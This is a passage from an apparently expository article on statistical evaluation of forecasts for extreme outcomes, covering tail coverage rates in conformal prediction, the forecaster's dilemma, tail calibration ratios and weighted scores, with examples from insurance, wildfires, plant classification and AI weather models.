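The separate calibration matters most for skewed outcomes. In a simulation with a long tail of low values, standard 90% intervals of the form "prediction plus or minus q" covered 90.5% of outcomes. The other 9.5% all fell below the interval, nearly twice the intended 5%. The large errors below the prediction determined q, so the upper end was higher than it needed to be. With separate calibration, 4.8% of outcomes fell below the interval and 4.1% above, and the average interval was 15% wider.

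The paper applies the method to daily returns on three exchange-traded funds. Investors often measure risk by value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated probability, such as 10%. The lower end of a tail-specific interval estimates this loss directly. Too many returns fell below the lower ends given by a standard volatility model and by ordinary two-sided conformal intervals. When the ends were calibrated separately, the share of returns below the lower end came closest to the 10% target. Market data aren't exchangeable, so the paper uses an adaptive version of the method that guarantees the miss rate only in the long run.

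#### How the split affects width

A user who cares only about average coverage can split the misses between the two sides in any way, and the split can greatly affect the interval's width. Suppose an outcome is always at least 1 and exceeds any higher value y with probability 1/y. A 90% interval that misses 5% of outcomes on each side runs from 1.05 to 20. One that misses 10% above and none below runs from 1 to 10, less than half the width.

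An unequal split can shorten intervals when the upper tail is heavy. *Geometry of tail allocation in conformal prediction intervals* considers outcomes for which the value exceeded with a small probability s grows roughly in proportion to s^(−ξ), where a larger ξ means a heavier tail. Allowing a miss probability of α/2 instead of α above the interval multiplies its upper end by about 2^ξ. Allowing the other α/2 below the interval raises its lower end very little if low outcomes are packed closely together. For small α, the equal split therefore gives intervals about 2^ξ times as long as the shortest possible ones. This factor is 1.41 for ξ = 0.5 and 2 for ξ = 1.

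When both tails are heavy with the same ξ, moving all the misses to one side is a mistake, because the other end then has to go very far out. Let c be the share of misses above the interval, and let γ be the size of the lower tail relative to the upper. For small α, the length is proportional to

c^(−ξ) + γ(1 − c)^(−ξ),

which is smallest at c = 1/(1 + γ^(1/(ξ + 1))). An equal split is best only when γ = 1, meaning that the two tails have the same scale. For lighter tails such as the lognormal, with low outcomes close together, an equal split still gives longer intervals, but the ratio of the two lengths approaches 1 as α shrinks.

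The paper tests a rule that chooses the split to minimise the width of the fitted intervals before calibration. It uses 24,944 totals of French motor insurance claims and the final sizes of 72,685 US wildfires, both with a long upper tail. At a nominal 95%, the results were:

| Data and split | Average coverage | Below the interval | Above the interval | Length relative to equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
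| Claims, equal | 95.0% | 2.46% | 2.53% | 1 |
| Claims, chosen for width | 95.1% | 0.02% | 4.91% | 0.605 |
| Wildfires, equal | 97.7% | 0.41% | 1.90% | 1 |
| Wildfires, chosen for width | 95.4% | 0.00% | 4.62% | 0.416 |

Part of the reduction in interval length for wildfires comes from removing excess coverage, since the equal split covered almost 98% of fires. The claims comparison is clearer because length fell by about 40% while coverage barely changed.

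But these shorter intervals are worse for anyone worried about extreme outcomes. The share of claims above the interval nearly doubled, and the share of wildfires above it rose by a factor of 2.4. In the example with probability 1/y, the equal split covers half of the outcomes above 10, while the shorter interval covers none. Minimising width at a fixed average coverage tends to put the misses where outcomes are most spread out, which is usually among the extremes.

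### Coverage of rare classes

In classification, a model with a prediction set lists the categories that might be correct, and "tail" usually means the rare categories. Liu, Huang and Ong (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification*, order the classes by frequency. The head is the smallest group of classes that together account for at least a chosen share η of cases, and the tail is all the other classes. Tail coverage is then

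P(Y ∈ C(X) | Y is in a tail class).

Like the tail coverage rate, this measure is a form of outcome-conditional coverage, but it selects outcomes by frequency instead of size. The two can disagree when the rare classes are not the most extreme ones. For example, a river with a dry-season level near 100 cm and a wet-season level near 300 cm is rarely at 200 cm. If a model sorts levels into ranges, its prediction sets could miss most cases in the rare middle range and still cover all the highest levels.

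Together, the "tail" classes can also make up a large share of the data. In their main comparison, Liu and colleagues set η = 50%, so the tail contains up to half of all images.

#### Shifting coverage from common to rare classes

Their method, called TACP, adds a penalty to the conformal score of a head class when the model ranks it low for a particular image:

new score = old score + λ × max(rank − k, 0),

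where λ and k are settings and rank 1 is the most likely class. Tail classes get no penalty. A class enters the prediction set if its score is below a calibrated threshold. The penalty removes unlikely head classes from the sets, so the threshold has to rise to keep average coverage at 90%, and the higher threshold lets in more tail classes.

On a version of the ImageNet photo collection with 1,000 classes of very unequal size, standard sets based on the model's ranking had a gap of 8.83 percentage points between head and tail coverage. TACP reduced the gap to 1.02 points, while the average set grew from 23.2 to 25.6 classes. Calibrating the head and the tail separately gave a gap of 1.87 points with 24.1 classes, so most of the improvement is possible without the new score. These gaps are averages of absolute differences, so random variation would make them positive even if true coverage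 were equal.

#### When each class has its own guarantee

Individual classes can have very poor coverage even when the head and tail have equal coverage as groups. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) measures coverage separately for each class y, as P(Y ∈ C(X) | Y = y). Its main data set has photographs of 1,081 plant species, many with only a few images. Standard 90% prediction sets contained 1.57 species on average, but 421 species had coverage of 50% or less.

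Small samples explain some of those low scores, since 69% of the species had fewer than ten test images. Even if every species had true coverage of 90%, a species with two test images would score 50% or less about 19% of the time. The probability is lower for any other number of images, so chance alone would produce at most about 205 species with scores that low, around half the number observed.

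Calibrating each species separately left none with coverage at or below 50%, but increased the average prediction set to 780 species, too many to be much help to a user identifying a plant. A species with fewer than nine calibration images has no finite threshold at the 90% level, so the method has to include it in almost every set.

Ding and colleagues propose a compromise that divides the model's probability for each species by that species' frequency in the training data, so a rare species needs a much smaller probability to enter the set. It averaged 2.57 species per set and left 180 species with coverage at or below 50%. It still guarantees 90% coverage on average, but not for any particular species.

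A classifier can have poor coverage of rare classes even if its probabilities are correct. Suppose a common plant and a rare one look identical in photographs, and 95% of such photographs show the common plant. The smallest set with at least 90% probability contains only the common plant, so it includes the correct plant for 95% of these photographs but never covers the rare one.

### Very high nominal levels

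Some authors also associate tail coverage with intervals at a very high nominal level, such as P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 0.999. The tail is then the 0.1% of outcomes that the forecaster is willing to miss. Split conformal prediction needs at least 999 calibration cases to give a finite interval at this level, or 1,999 if it calibrates the two ends separately and splits the 0.1% equally between them.

This is still average coverage with a smaller α, so the tail coverage rate can be as low as 90% for the largest 1% of outcomes and zero for the largest 0.1%.

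### The measures side by side

In the table, a "correct forecast" gives the true probabilities for each case, with intervals or sets at a nominal 90% unless stated otherwise.

| Measure | What it conditions on | When the forecaster knows this | Score of a correct forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail coverage rate | Outcome beyond a threshold | After the outcome | Usually below 90% |
| Worst-covered units | Unit among the 10% with the lowest coverage | After scoring all units | Below 90%; about 77% for 20 independent steps |
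| Groups chosen in advance | Group membership | Before the forecast | 90% |
| Misses by side | Nothing; average over all cases | Not applicable | α⁺ above and α⁻ below |
| Rare classes | True class is rare | After the outcome | Often below 90% |
| Very high nominal level | Nothing; average over all cases | Not applicable | The nominal level, such as 99.9% |

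## Why a correct forecast can fail the test

In the earlier river example, the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of river levels every day, so it contains none of the highest 5% of levels and half of the highest 10%. If the forecaster has no information about any particular day, this interval comes from the correct forecast, and the forecaster scores zero or 50% without having made a mistake, depending on which of the two groups is tested.

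Better information reduces the shortfall but rarely removes it. The main objection to the tail coverage rate is that a correct forecast can score far below its nominal level, while a forecaster who exaggerates can score higher.

### How coverage falls as outcomes grow

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, use a model that is simple enough to give the shortfall exactly. The outcome Y is the sum of a part μ that the forecaster knows and noise that nobody can predict:

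Y given μ is N(μ, σ²), and μ is N(0, 1 − σ²),

where N(m, v) is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v. Over all cases, Y has mean 0 and variance 1, so an outcome of 2 is two standard deviations above average, and about 2.3% of outcomes are higher. The noise makes up a share σ² of the variance, which means that R², the share the forecaster can explain, is 1 − σ².

The ideal forecast is N(μ, σ²), and its 90% interval is μ ± zσ with z = 1.645. This interval contains the outcome with probability 90% for every value of μ.

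Now take only the cases where the outcome was some high value y. In these cases μ was probably above average, but the noise probably was too. Lerch and colleagues give the distribution of μ among them, which is normal with mean (1 − σ²)y and variance σ²(1 − σ²). The forecast error Y − μ therefore has mean σ²y and the same variance. Dividing the error by σ gives a normal variable with mean σy and standard deviation √(1 − σ²), and the interval contains the outcome when this variable lies between −z and z. Coverage at Y = y is therefore

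Φ((z − σy)/√(1 − σ²)) − Φ((−z − σy)/√(1 − σ²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

If σ² = 2/3, the forecaster can explain a third of the variance, and the interval extends 1.34 on either side of μ. At y = 2, the average error is 1.33, almost the same distance, so coverage is about 51%. At y = 3, the average error is 2, and coverage is about 8%. If noise makes up only a tenth of the variance, coverage is about 85% at y = 2 and 77% at y = 3.

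### A worse forecast with a better score

Lerch and colleagues compare the ideal forecaster with an "extremist", who has the same information but adds 2.5 to every forecast. The extremist's 90% interval is μ + 2.5 ± zσ. The table shows the coverage of both forecasters' intervals, calculated with the formula above and its equivalent for the shifted interval.

| Cases | Ideal, σ² = 2/3 | Extremist, σ² = 2/3 | Ideal, σ² = 0.1 |
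|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | 8% | 90% |
| Y = 0 | over 99% | 1% | 92% |
| Y = 1 | 92% | 15% | 90% |
| Y = 2 | 51% | 65% | 85% |
| Y = 3 | 8% | 96% | 77% |
| Top 5% of outcomes | 48% | 65% | 84% |

With σ² = 2/3, an analyst who looked only at the tail coverage rate for the top 5% would prefer the extremist, whose intervals miss 92% of all outcomes.

The same reversal occurs with ordinary error measures. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes with σ² = 2/3 and scored point forecasts from three forecasters. The third knows nothing about μ and always predicts 0.

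| Forecast | Mean absolute error, all cases | Mean absolute error, top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always 0 | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

If the analyst scores only the top 5% of cases, the extremist still ranks first, even when the score covers the whole forecast distribution instead of a single number.

In the river example, where the forecaster has no daily information, exaggeration raises the tail coverage rate even more. If river levels are normally distributed, moving the interval up to start at the 95th percentile, without changing its width, raises the rate for the top 5% from zero to almost 100%, while average coverage falls from 90% to 5%.

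### The forecaster's dilemma

Lerch and colleagues call this problem the forecaster's dilemma. If people judge forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting a catastrophe becomes a worthwhile strategy, and skilful forecasters look incompetent. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, for instance, commentators attributed superior ability to the economists who had predicted it. After the L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people in 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn the public. The Supreme Court cleared them in 2015.

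*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies the forecast that scores best in such an evaluation. If the score is the squared error among outcomes above t, the best point forecast is the mean of those outcomes, however unlikely they are. In the normal model, a forecaster with no information would then score best by always predicting 2.06, the average of the top 5% of outcomes, instead of 0, the average of all outcomes.

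The underlying reason goes back to Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*. They describe forecasts and outcomes by their joint distribution, which factors in two ways. With square brackets for a distribution, F for the forecast and Y for the outcome, these are

[F, Y] = [F] [Y | F] and [F, Y] = [Y] [F | Y].

The first, the calibration-refinement factorization, combines how often the forecaster issues each forecast with the outcomes that follow. A correct forecast must satisfy [Y | F] = F, meaning that among all days with a given forecast, the outcomes have the stated distribution. The second, the likelihood-base rate factorization, combines how often each outcome occurs with the forecasts that preceded it. Average coverage within groups of similar forecasts comes from [Y | F], while the tail coverage rate comes from [F | Y].

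There is no equally simple condition that [F | Y] should satisfy. In *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, Tichy (2023) uses Bayes' rule to show that the right average forecast for a given outcome depends on the whole distribution of forecasts. A small car dealer who sells ten luxury cars in a day has probably had the best day in a decade, and even a good forecast was probably too low. A supermarket that sells ten bottles of orange juice has probably had a poor day, and the forecast was probably too high. When an item sells nothing, any forecast of its average sales was too high, because average sales are above zero for any item that ever sells.

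### Testing the argument

The objection to the tail coverage rate has five steps:

1. Among cases with the same correct forecast, a 90% interval contains 90% of the outcomes.
2. The tail coverage rate selects cases by their outcome, which the forecaster did not know.
3. Cases with high outcomes include many in which the outcome was high compared with the forecast, so the intervals miss more than 10% of them.
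4. A rate below 90% is therefore not evidence that the forecast is wrong.
5. A forecaster can raise the rate by exaggerating, so the rate is a poor target.

For a continuous outcome, the first step is true by definition, but only if the forecast is correct. Split conformal prediction guarantees 90% coverage on average, not for each forecast, so a low tail score from a conformal method may well reflect a real fault. The second step is also true by definition, even when the threshold is fixed in advance.

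*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the third step for point forecasts. Among cases with the same information, the ideal forecast of the mean is too low on average for outcomes above a threshold, provided that outcomes on both sides are possible. Raising the threshold never reduces this shortfall. But when an analyst pools different places and dates, the mix of cases changes with the threshold, so the shortfall need not grow steadily.

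For intervals, the third step can fail even when the information is the same. Let p be the correct forecast's probability that the outcome exceeds t. A central 90% interval leaves out the top 5% of the forecast distribution. If p is 5% or less, the whole interval lies at or below t, so every outcome above t is a miss. If p is between 5% and 95%, the interval misses a share 5%/p of the outcomes above t. At p = 75%, that is one in 15, so tail coverage is 93%, above the nominal 90%.

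The low score comes from extremes that occur when p is small. Suppose the correct probability of a flood is 75% on 40 days and 1% on another 1,000 days. The forecaster expects 30 floods in the first group and 10 in the second. The intervals miss 2 of the 30 and all of the 10, so the tail coverage rate is 28 out of 40, or 70%. To cover the 10 floods in the second group, the forecaster would have to extend the intervals to flood level on all 1,000 days, even though a flood is very unlikely on each of them.

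The fourth step follows whenever enough extreme outcomes are surprises. It doesn't explain every low score, because a correct forecast has a particular expected score, and a model can score below that.

The fifth step is right about the extremist, but a check of average coverage would expose the extremist, whose intervals cover only 8% of outcomes. Subtler changes can raise the tail coverage rate and still pass that check. With σ² = 2/3, the ideal forecaster could choose an interval with 9% of outcomes below it and 1% above, instead of 5% on each side. Average coverage stays at 90% and the interval becomes 11% wider, but coverage of the top 5% of outcomes rises from 48% to 84%. Both intervals come from the same correct forecast, so the higher score reflects a different choice of interval, not better forecasting. Someone planning flood defences might prefer this interval, but it would cover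 very low outcomes, such as droughts, poorly.

### Record temperatures

Weather forecasters have had the same problem when comparing AI models with physics-based ones. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) looked at land temperatures in 2022 and counted how many local heat records were above every member of an ensemble, which is a set of 50 or more forecasts for the same place and time. This is a miss rate for the tail, with the highest member as the interval's upper end.

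| Ensemble | Records above every member | Records observed per record forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based (IFS) | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| IFS with statistical correction | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherNext 2 (AI) | 9–17% | 0.97 |

The ranges cover forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead, and the last column is for three days ahead. WeatherNext 2 predicted records about as often as they happened, and its forecasts of how far temperatures would exceed the old record were also reliable. It still missed 9–17% of records. If its 64 members and the outcome came from the same distribution, the outcome would be above every member in 1 case in 65, or 1.5%. That rate is for all outcomes, and records are the extreme ones, so a miss rate several times higher among records is compatible with good calibration.

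The corrected physics ensemble missed just as few records, but partly because it forecast slightly too many, a side effect that the miss rate alone would not reveal. Wessel and colleagues also used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and what happened (1 or 0), averaged over all cases. At three days ahead, the correction improved the physics ensemble's score by 14%, whereas WeatherNext 2's score was 24% better than the uncorrected ensemble's.

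Van Velthoven and colleagues found a more striking case among heat records that beat the old record by more than two standard deviations of the yearly maximum for that month. The physics-based ensemble predicted such records two days ahead about eight times as often as they occurred. In the 28 cases where one did occur, WeatherNext 2's error was 18% larger than the physics ensemble's. But WeatherNext 2 was 61% better on a score that covers the same tail and includes all cases, not just those 28. The sample of 28 is small, and several cases may belong to the same heatwave. The physics ensemble predicted too many records here but too few in the study by Wessel and colleagues, which used different data for the true temperatures and counted records broken by any margin.

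Biegert and colleagues compared point forecasts from three AI models and one physics-based model. The physics-based model tended to do best when they scored only the observed extremes, and the AI models generally did better on scores that also penalise false alarms. The AI models forecast too few extremes and missed more of them, while the physics-based model raised more false alarms. But one of the scores that penalise false alarms has its own bias towards cautious forecasts, because it penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss when forecast and outcome are equally far from the threshold.

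### Reasons to report the rate anyway

People who live by a river care how often the forecast interval misses a flood, even if coverage is high on ordinary days. Van Velthoven and colleagues, who set out the objection in detail, still regard results for realized extremes as a useful description of performance. Randahl and colleagues go further and treat coverage within ranges of the outcome as a goal in itself, calibrating each range separately to pursue it.

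The tail coverage rate is similar to the sensitivity of a medical test, which is the share of people with a disease who test positive. Both start from cases in which the event happened and count how many the method caught. Coverage among cases with the same forecast is more like the test's predictive value, the share of people with a positive result who have the disease. A test that always comes back positive has a sensitivity of 100%, so doctors use sensitivity together with a count of how many healthy people test positive.

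Two-day forecasts of wind records in 2020 show why both numbers matter. According to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the physics-based model predicted 43% of the records that occurred, and 25% of its predicted records came true. For the AI model GraphCast, the figures were 22% and 62%. The physics-based model is better for someone more concerned about missing a record, and GraphCast is better for someone more concerned about false alarms. The harmonic mean of the two figures, a common summary, was 0.32 for both models.

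The analogy is a good reason to report the rate, but not to compare it with 90%. A medical test has no nominal sensitivity, whereas a 90% interval has a stated coverage that readers naturally expect to hold for floods too. For a correct forecast, that coverage applies to groups of cases that the forecaster could identify in advance.

Another reply is that the problem shrinks as the inputs become more informative. In the normal model, the ideal forecast covers 48% of the top 5% of outcomes when noise makes up two thirds of the variance, and 84% when it makes up a tenth. The extremist, who adds 2.5 to the forecast, also loses the advantage. With σ² = 0.1 the intervals are much narrower, and the extremist's contain almost no outcomes of 3, compared with 77% for the ideal forecast. Lerch and colleagues likewise find that the ideal forecast ranks first when the noise is small enough, even if only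 the top 5% of cases count.

Smaller exaggerations still improve tail coverage. With σ² = 0.1, adding 0.2 to every forecast raises coverage at y = 2 from 85% to 92%, while average coverage falls from 90% to 83%. Informative inputs reduce how much a forecaster can gain by exaggerating, and how far they can exaggerate and still gain, but they don't remove the incentive.

### A treatment effect that is always missed when large

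Coverage can also depend on the outcome even without unpredictable noise. *On the Relationship Between Prediction Intervals, Tests of Sharp Nulls and Inference* (Alvarez and Ferman, 2025) gives an example about the effect of a treatment on one person or farm. Let Y(0) be the result without the treatment and Y(1) the result with it. The effect is τ = Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe directly because a treated farm has no untreated result.

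In the example, Y(0) is standard normal and the treatment doubles it, so Y(1) = 2Y(0) and the effect τ equals Y(0). An analyst who knows the distribution of Y(0), but not the doubling, observes Y(1) and reports the interval Y(1) ± 1.96. The interval contains τ exactly when Y(0) is between −1.96 and 1.96, which has probability 95%, so it is a valid 95% prediction interval.

Given the size of the effect, though, coverage is either 100% or zero, because the interval contains every effect between −1.96 and 1.96 and no others. The tail coverage rate for the largest 2.5% of effects is therefore zero. Alvarez and Ferman use the example to show that a valid prediction interval may not be valid once we condition on the effect that occurred.

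The example supports only part of the objection, because the interval is not an ideal forecast. An analyst who knew about the doubling could halve the observed result and state the effect exactly. In the river example at the start, the score was also zero, but the forecaster had no further information to use.

### What a low score shows

A low tail coverage rate means that the intervals missed many of the extremes that occurred, which matters to users even if the forecast was correct. If the intervals contained only 48% of the highest river levels, a town should not treat the intervals' upper ends as safe limits, even if no forecaster with the same information could have done better.

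The tail coverage rate doesn't show whether the model is flawed or the extremes were unpredictable from its inputs. It also depends on the data used as the truth. When Wessel and colleagues checked the AI ensembles against weather stations instead of gridded data, 50–52% of records were above every ensemble member, compared with at most 21% with the gridded data.

If a model gives a full probability distribution, an analyst can calculate the tail coverage rate it should have if it is correct. For central 90% intervals, and provided that no p is above 95%, the expected share of misses is

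(sum of the smaller of p and 5% over all cases) / (sum of p over all cases).

In the flood example this is 12/40, which gives the tail coverage rate of 70%. An observed rate of 40% over many independent floods would then be evidence against the forecast, whereas 68% would not. This comparison requires p, so it isn't possible for methods that report only the two ends of the interval. It also relies on the model's own probabilities, so a model that gives every flood a tiny probability has only a very low coverage rate to match. Checking those probabilities requires tests that also count the cases in which no extreme occurred, such as the one in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024).

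A bad forecast can also have a tail coverage rate of 90%. If the inputs explain only a third of the variance, as in the normal model with σ² = 2/3, central intervals from a correct forecast would contain about 48% of the top 5% of outcomes. A rate of 90% would suggest that the intervals are too wide or too high, or that the forecaster deliberately put most of the misses at the lower end.

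## Tests that a correct forecast passes

Comparing the tail coverage rate with 90% can't separate a correct forecast from a faulty one. Other checks can, because a correct forecast passes them on average even when most extremes are unpredictable. These checks require only auto-calibration, which means that across all the occasions when the forecast distribution is F, the outcomes follow F. A forecaster who always issues the river's long-run distribution meets this requirement, and so does one who makes full use of rainfall data.

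### The coverage that a forecast implies

The benchmark of 70% in the flood example came from a formula for central 90% intervals. A more general version works for any interval. For each case, let p be the probability that F gives to outcomes above t, which is 1 − F(t). Let a be the probability that F gives to the part of the interval above t. If the forecast is correct, then among cases with the same F, a share p of outcomes exceeds t, and a share a both exceeds t and lies inside the interval. By the law of total expectation, averaging over all forecasts gives the overall probability of each event. Dividing one by the other gives the expected tail coverage rate:

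P(Y ∈ C | Y > t) = E[a] / E[p].

The river forecaster with no daily information always ends the interval at the 95th percentile. If t is the 90th percentile, a is 0.05 and p is 0.10, so the implied rate is 50%, which matches the rate this forecaster gets.

With real data, the analyst calculates the benchmark by adding up a over all test cases and dividing by the sum of p. The observed rate will differ from this benchmark by chance. In the flood example, the standard deviation of that difference is about 7 percentage points if the days are independent.

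The extremist also fails against this benchmark. In the normal model with σ² = 2/3, the extremist's intervals cover 65% of the top 5% of outcomes, while the ideal forecaster's cover 48%. The ideal forecast implies a rate of 48%, but the extremist's forecasts imply about 93%, so the extremist's coverage is 28 points below the implied rate.

The general version still needs a full forecast distribution and relies on the forecaster's own probabilities. If a forecaster gives every day a 1% chance of flooding, the implied tail coverage rate for central 90% intervals is zero, and the observed rate would also be zero even if it flooded on one day in ten. Comparing the number of floods with the number the forecasts imply would reveal the problem.

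### Grouping cases by the forecast

An analyst who has only intervals can group the cases by something known before the outcome, such as the upper end of the interval. If the forecast is correct, coverage should be 90% in any such group.

In the flood example, only the 40 high-risk days have intervals that extend above flood level, and a correct forecaster expects to cover 36 of them. Coverage should also be 90% on the other 1,000 days, with about 50 outcomes above their intervals. The ten unexpected floods are among these 50. By contrast, Boruah's intervals for steel covered only 75.8% of the samples with the highest predicted strength, which is a real fault.

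Misses above and below the interval need to be counted separately within each group. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* shows why with the example of an "unfocused" forecaster. The outcome is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The forecaster tosses a coin and issues either a uniform distribution from −1 to 1, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 0.9, or one from 0 to 2, with a 90% interval from 0.1 to 1.9. Each interval contains 90% of outcomes, so coverage is right in both groups. But the misses are all above the first interval and all below the second, whereas a correct forecast would have 5% of outcomes on each side.

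Grouping cases by forecast tests whether high forecasts are reliable, but not whether the model makes enough of them. If a model rarely predicts an interval with a high upper end, the high-forecast group contains few cases, and most extreme outcomes occur in cases with ordinary forecasts.

Size-stratified coverage, which groups cases by interval width, has a similar weakness. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues point out in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2026) that it can't reveal faults in split conformal intervals based on absolute errors, because those intervals all have the same width and every case falls into one group.

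### Tail calibration

Tail calibration tests whether a forecaster is right about how often outcomes exceed a high threshold and by how much. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, by Allen, Koh, Segers and Ziegel, introduced the test, which uses two ratios.

The occurrence ratio is the number of outcomes above t divided by the number forecast:

(number of cases with Y > t) / (sum of 1 − F(t) over all cases).

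An occurrence ratio above 1 means the forecaster underestimated how often extremes happen. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) uses this ratio for record heat, with 0.97 records observed for each one that WeatherNext 2 forecast.

The severity ratio concerns the size of the extremes. It starts from the excess distribution, which is the forecast for how far the outcome will exceed t if it does:

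F_t(x) = (F(t + x) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)), for x ≥ 0.

The excess probability integral transform, Z = F_t(Y − t), is the forecast distribution of the excess, F_t, evaluated at the excess that occurred. Suppose a forecast gives a river a 10% chance of rising above 350 cm and a 4% chance of rising above 380 cm. If the river peaks at 380 cm, Z is (0.96 − 0.90)/0.10 = 0.6, meaning that 60% of the forecast probability above 350 cm was for peaks below 380 cm. If the forecasts are right about severity, the values of Z are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The severity ratio is the share of extreme cases with Z at or below a number u, and it should equal u for every u between 0 and 1.

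Converting the excess to a probability avoids a problem of scale. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the chance that the excess is below any fixed number of centimetres falls towards zero as the threshold t rises. If compared in centimetres, two heavy-tailed distributions would therefore look alike at a high threshold even if their tails were very different.

Multiplying the two ratios gives the combined ratio, which should also equal u:

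(number of cases with Y > t and Z ≤ u) / (sum of 1 − F(t) over all cases).

A correct forecast passes at any threshold t. For a given forecast distribution F, the numerator counts outcomes between t and the point below which a share u of F's probability above t lies. If F is correct, an outcome falls in this range with probability u(1 − F(t)). Averaged over forecasts, the expected numerator is therefore u times the expected denominator.

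The formal definition requires the combined ratio to approach u as the threshold t rises towards the largest possible outcome. Too few observations exceed the highest thresholds to check this, so Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, define tail calibration at a fixed threshold instead.

#### Reading the plots

Analysts plot the combined ratio against u, with one curve for each of several thresholds. If the forecast is tail-calibrated, the curves lie close to the diagonal. If they don't, plots of the occurrence ratio against the threshold and the severity ratio against u help to find the cause. A severity curve below the diagonal means that too few values of Z are small, so outcomes exceeded the threshold by more than forecast and the forecast tail is too light. A severity curve above the diagonal means that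 the forecast tail is too heavy.

The plots detect the unfocused forecaster, even though its average coverage is correct at every nominal level. At t = 0.9, the forecaster gives an exceedance probability of 55% or 5%, depending on a coin flip, so the average is 30%. Only 10% of outcomes exceed 0.9, so the occurrence ratio is one third.

A forecast can also pass the tail checks but fail the ordinary ones if it is correct above some threshold and wrong below it.

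#### Why both ratios are necessary

A forecaster can get the severity of extreme outcomes right and their frequency badly wrong. If the forecast probability of exceeding every high level is ten times too large, dividing by 1 − F(t) cancels the error, and Z is still uniform.

Wessel and colleagues trained wind forecasting models with a penalty only for uneven values of Z, ignoring frequency. The values became more uniform, but the forecasts became much worse on every other measure. The incentive resembles the forecaster's dilemma, because Z uses only the cases where an extreme occurred.

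A forecast can also get the frequency of extreme outcomes right but underestimate their size. Allen and colleagues describe a "misinformed" forecaster predicting outcomes that follow an exponential distribution whose rate changes from case to case. The forecaster uses a rate drawn independently from the same population, so the forecast probability of exceeding any threshold is exactly right on average. But very large outcomes occur mostly when the true rate is low, and the forecaster's rate on those occasions is no lower than usual. The excesses are therefore far larger than forecast, and nearly all values of Z approach 1 as the threshold rises.

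#### Forecasts with little information

A forecaster can be tail calibrated without using all the available information. Another simulation by Allen and colleagues, with a million cases and a rate that again varies, compares three forecasters. The ideal forecaster knows the rate, a "climatological" one always issues the overall distribution of outcomes, and an extremist divides the true rate by 1.4, which makes every forecast too high. The first two pass, but the extremist fails at every threshold and forecasts outcomes in the top 1% about 2.4 times as often as they occur.

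To separate the ideal forecaster from the climatological one, Allen and colleagues split the cases into three groups by the true rate and repeated the check in each. The ideal forecaster passed in all three and the climatological one failed. The true rate is unknown in practice, but an analyst can instead group cases by an input such as season or recent rainfall.

#### Heavy rain in central Europe

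Allen and colleagues applied the plots to 81,548 one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 weather stations in 2017 and 2018. They used thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 mm, roughly the 97th, 99th and 99.5th percentiles of past measurements. They compared the raw forecast, an ensemble of 51 simulations from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, with a smoothed version and two statistical corrections. One correction was based on a logistic distribution and the other on a generalized extreme value distribution, which can have a heavier tail.

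| Forecast | All outcomes | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble | Too narrow and too wet | Poor, and worse at higher thresholds |
| Smoothed ensemble | Worse than the raw ensemble | Better than the raw ensemble |
| Logistic correction | Well calibrated | Tail too light |
| Extreme value correction | Well calibrated | Close to calibrated |

The logistic correction would have looked better than the extreme value correction on the usual checks. It was well calibrated overall, and its average accuracy, measured by the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), was about 1% better. Only the tail plots showed that it underestimated heavy rain.

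But the evidence for the extreme value correction is mixed. Allen and colleagues tested frequency with a binomial test and severity by testing whether the values of Z were uniform. All the other methods failed both tests at 10 and 15 mm, with p-values of almost zero. For the extreme value correction, the p-values at 5, 10 and 15 mm were 0.59, 0.13 and 0.04 for frequency, and 0.00, 0.01 and 0.83 for severity. It failed on severity at the two lower thresholds and narrowly failed on frequency at the highest. The tests assume independent cases, but neighbouring stations often get rain from the same storm, so the evidence against the correction is probably weaker than these p-values suggest. Its pass on severity at 15 mm is also weak evidence, because only about 400 cases would exceed a 99.5th percentile.

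An appendix repeats the analysis with a separate threshold for each station. In that analysis, the values of Z were uneven for every method and the corrected forecasts had too light a tail, which is hard to reconcile with the main result.

### Weighted scores

Calibration tests don't rank forecasters who all pass. For that, analysts use a proper scoring rule, a score whose expected value is best when the forecast equals the true distribution. The CRPS is a common choice, and lower values are better:

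CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome y is at most z and 0 otherwise. For each level z, the squared term is the Brier score for the event that the outcome exceeds z, and the integral adds these up over all levels.

The threshold-weighted CRPS integrates the squared error of the forecast distribution F over only the levels above t. If the outcome is below t, the score is the integral of (1 − F(z))² above t, which penalises any probability the forecaster gave to extremes. Every case therefore counts, including those with no extreme outcome. An extremist forecaster is penalised for each false alarm, and no forecaster with the same information can expect to beat the ideal forecast. The climatological forecaster passes the test for tail calibration but generally scores worse than the ideal one.

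The censored likelihood score is similar but uses logarithms. If the outcome y exceeds t, the score is −log f(y), where f is the forecast density. Otherwise, it is −log F(t). Neither score depends on the shape of the forecast below t, so analysts often add an ordinary score to cover the rest of the distribution.

#### How a wrong tail can escape a score

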